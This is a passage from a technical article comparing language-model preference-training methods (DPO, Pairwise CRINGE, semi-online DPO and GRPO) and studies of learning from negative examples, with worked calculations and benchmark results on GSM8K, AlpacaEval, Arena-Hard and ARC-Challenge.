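Suppose the winner has 100 tokens and β is 0.1, the value used on GSM8K. At the start of training, DPO raises the winner's log probability with a weight of 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, and the cross-entropy term adds 1/100, or 0.01. As the margin grows, DPO's weight shrinks while the cross-entropy weight stays at 0.01. The two are equal when the margin has grown by about 22. When it has grown by 50, DPO's weight is down to 0.0007, and the cross-entropy weight is about 15 times as large.

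In the same situation, a Pairwise CRINGE gate with b = −10 and τ = 10 would fall from 0.5 to 0.007 as the margin grew from −10 to 40. This would almost eliminate the pressure to keep the winner likely and the loser unlikely. That may be harmless for a pair the model has already learned, but training on other pairs continues to change the model's weights. A fixed term would resist any resulting drop in the winner's probability.

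It is less clear whether the fixed term helps outside reasoning. Pang and colleagues did not test it on general instructions. They also note that the model itself generated their pairs, so both solutions were already fairly probable, and that the term might not be needed for text from other models.

### More rounds or more data

A second round provides more training examples, and also newer ones generated by the updated model. The CRINGE experiments did not separate these two effects. Pang and colleagues separated them on GSM8K by running a single round with twice as many pairs. This raised accuracy from 73.1% to 74.8%, while two normal rounds raised it to 78.0%, so most of the gain from the second round did not come from the amount of data.

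These results also avoid a problem in several CRINGE tests, where the same classifier labelled the new responses and scored the final model. Here a program compared the model's answers to test problems with the known answers, so the model could not raise its score by learning a classifier's biases. This check misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A random guess on a multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, so some of the winning responses on ARC-Challenge were probably lucky guesses.

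On GSM8K, the gains shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth. One cause may be the fixed set of training problems. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs also fell, from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third, because the model no longer made mistakes on many of the questions and so gave no losing responses to pair. Pairwise CRINGE avoids this shortage by pairing the best and worst responses.

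### How often to write new responses

If fresh responses help, a model could write them far more often than once or twice in a training run. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model did this in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The researchers again included Sukhbaatar and Weston, as well as Jing Xu, who had worked on both CRINGE papers.

Their set-up keeps two copies of the model, one that generates responses and one that trains on them. After every s training steps, the generator receives the trained copy's weights. With s = 1, the latest model always generates the responses, so training is fully online. In offline training, the generator never changes. Training with values of s between these extremes is called semi-online.

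They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on 1,000 prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT. A reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the best and worst became a pair for DPO. Pairwise CRINGE chose pairs the same way in its second round. Training ran for 1,500 steps, so with s = 10, the copy of the model that writes the responses is updated up to 150 times.

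They also tested GRPO, a fully online method related to PPO. GRPO takes a group of responses to one prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If one of four responses gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the average is 0.25. Training then raises the probability of the good response with a weight of 0.75 and lowers that of each bad one with a weight of 0.25.

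The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, according to two judges, and scores on Arena-Hard, another automatic test of instruction following.

| Training | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 21.3% | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.3% | 39.4 | 38.2 |
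| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6% | 59.4% | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7% | 60.7% | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1% | 60.1% | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2% | 55.0% | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Semi-online training with s = 10 beat offline DPO on AlpacaEval by 28.4 points with one judge and 21.1 with the other. Fully online training added little on that test. The absolute scores are less trustworthy, because it is hard to believe that an 8-billion-parameter model gave better answers than GPT-4 Turbo four times out of five, and the second judge's figure was much lower. Semi-online training beat offline DPO in every comparison, though on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4o as the judge, the gain was only 4.8 points.

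The results were similar on math, where a program checked the answers. On the 500 problems of Math500, the untrained model got 47.4% right and offline DPO 53.7%. Semi-online DPO reached 58.9% with s = 100 and 57.2% with s = 10, and the two fully online methods scored between 58% and 59%. The standard errors were 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the differences among the methods that refreshed their data are too small to rank them.

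Updating the copy of the model that generates responses once every 100 steps was therefore enough on math. With this schedule, many machines can generate responses in parallel without waiting for each training step. Lanchantin and colleagues did not test a schedule as sparse as the two rounds of Pairwise CRINGE, so their results do not show how much of the benefit would come from a single update.

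The difference between offline and semi-online DPO on instruction following was still many times the one or two points that separated Pairwise CRINGE from DPO on AlpacaFarm. The two comparisons used different models and tests, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but the age of the training responses seems to matter much more than the choice between these two losses.

Lanchantin and colleagues' formula for DPO has no cross-entropy term for the winner, and it worked well on math as long as the responses were recent. That term was crucial for Llama-2 on GSM8K, but these results suggest it may matter less when the data are fresher or the starting model is better.

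### How models learn from wrong answers

None of the research since 2024 described here tests the CRINGE loss, but it is relevant to the assumption that a model given only examples of what is wrong can find something better among its own predictions. The loss relies on this assumption.

Hamdan and Yuret (2025) ran the clearest experiment on negative examples in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* They fine-tuned two copies of a model with ordinary cross-entropy, one on correct answers and the other on incorrect answers. To choose between the options in a multiple-choice question, they scored each option by its log probability under the first copy minus its log probability under the second.

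This example uses one of their questions, which substance is a compound, with made-up log probabilities per character. The first copy gives "table salt" −0.50 and "salt water" −0.45, so on its own it would choose the wrong answer. The second copy, trained on mistakes, gives them −0.60 and −0.30. Subtracting the second copy's values from the first's gives 0.10 for "table salt" and −0.15 for "salt water", so the combination chooses "table salt", the correct answer.

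| Model | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, no fine-tuning | 60.0% | 83.2% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 66.3% | 84.7% |
| With a second copy trained on incorrect answers | 81.2% | 96.3% |

HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short description. Two other models showed similar jumps.

The method needed very few incorrect answers. On ARC-Challenge, going from 64 to 128 of them raised accuracy by nearly 15 points, while doubling the number of correct answers typically added less than one point. The method worked about as well when the first copy had no fine-tuning. Hamdan and Yuret conclude that a hundred or so wrong answers can't have taught the model much science, so it must already have known the answers to most of the test questions, and the negative examples helped it separate them from plausible mistakes.

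This is encouraging for CRINGE, but the test is much easier than what CRINGE requires. The model only had to recognise the correct answer in a list that always included it. For CRINGE, the model must place a good token among its five most probable alternatives at every position, without being given a list.

Part of the gain may also have another explanation. Some phrases are probable whatever the question, and subtracting a second model's log probability cancels much of this effect. This might be why even absurd negatives helped. When Hamdan and Yuret trained the second copy on HellaSwag endings, such as "is playing the piano", accuracy on the science questions still reached 70%, higher than with fine-tuning on correct answers.

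Plausible mistakes were the most helpful negative examples. Wrong options from the same question worked better than answers to other science questions, which worked better than unrelated text. The researchers also found that training on correct answers hardly lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Pang and colleagues had seen a stronger form of this weakness, in which cross-entropy training on winning solutions made the losing ones more likely too.

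The finding about plausible mistakes favours collecting bad responses from the model under training, as CRINGE does from its second round on.

### Whether the model has a good alternative

The math experiments indicate more directly how often a model can supply its own good answers. Before any further training, Llama-2-70B-Chat solved 55.6% of the GSM8K test problems with a single attempt. When Pang and colleagues had it write 32 solutions and took the most common answer, it solved 70.7%. It therefore often produced the right solution to many of the problems it had got wrong on a single attempt.

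On some problems the model produced no good responses, and the later methods account for this. Pang and colleagues added a human solution to the winning responses on GSM8K, and on ARC-Challenge they dropped any question that the model never answered correctly. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped a math problem whenever the responses were all wrong or all right. GRPO does the same automatically, because every response in such a group has the average reward and so gets no weight.

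CRINGE has no such safeguard, so if a model cannot solve a problem, the loss still trains it to prefer one wrong step to another.

GRPO shares some of CRINGE's reliance on the model's own predictions. When it lowers the probability of a token in a bad response, the other tokens' logits rise in proportion to their probabilities, and nobody has checked those tokens either. GRPO differs because at least one response in the same group earned a higher reward, so the update also makes a better complete response more likely.
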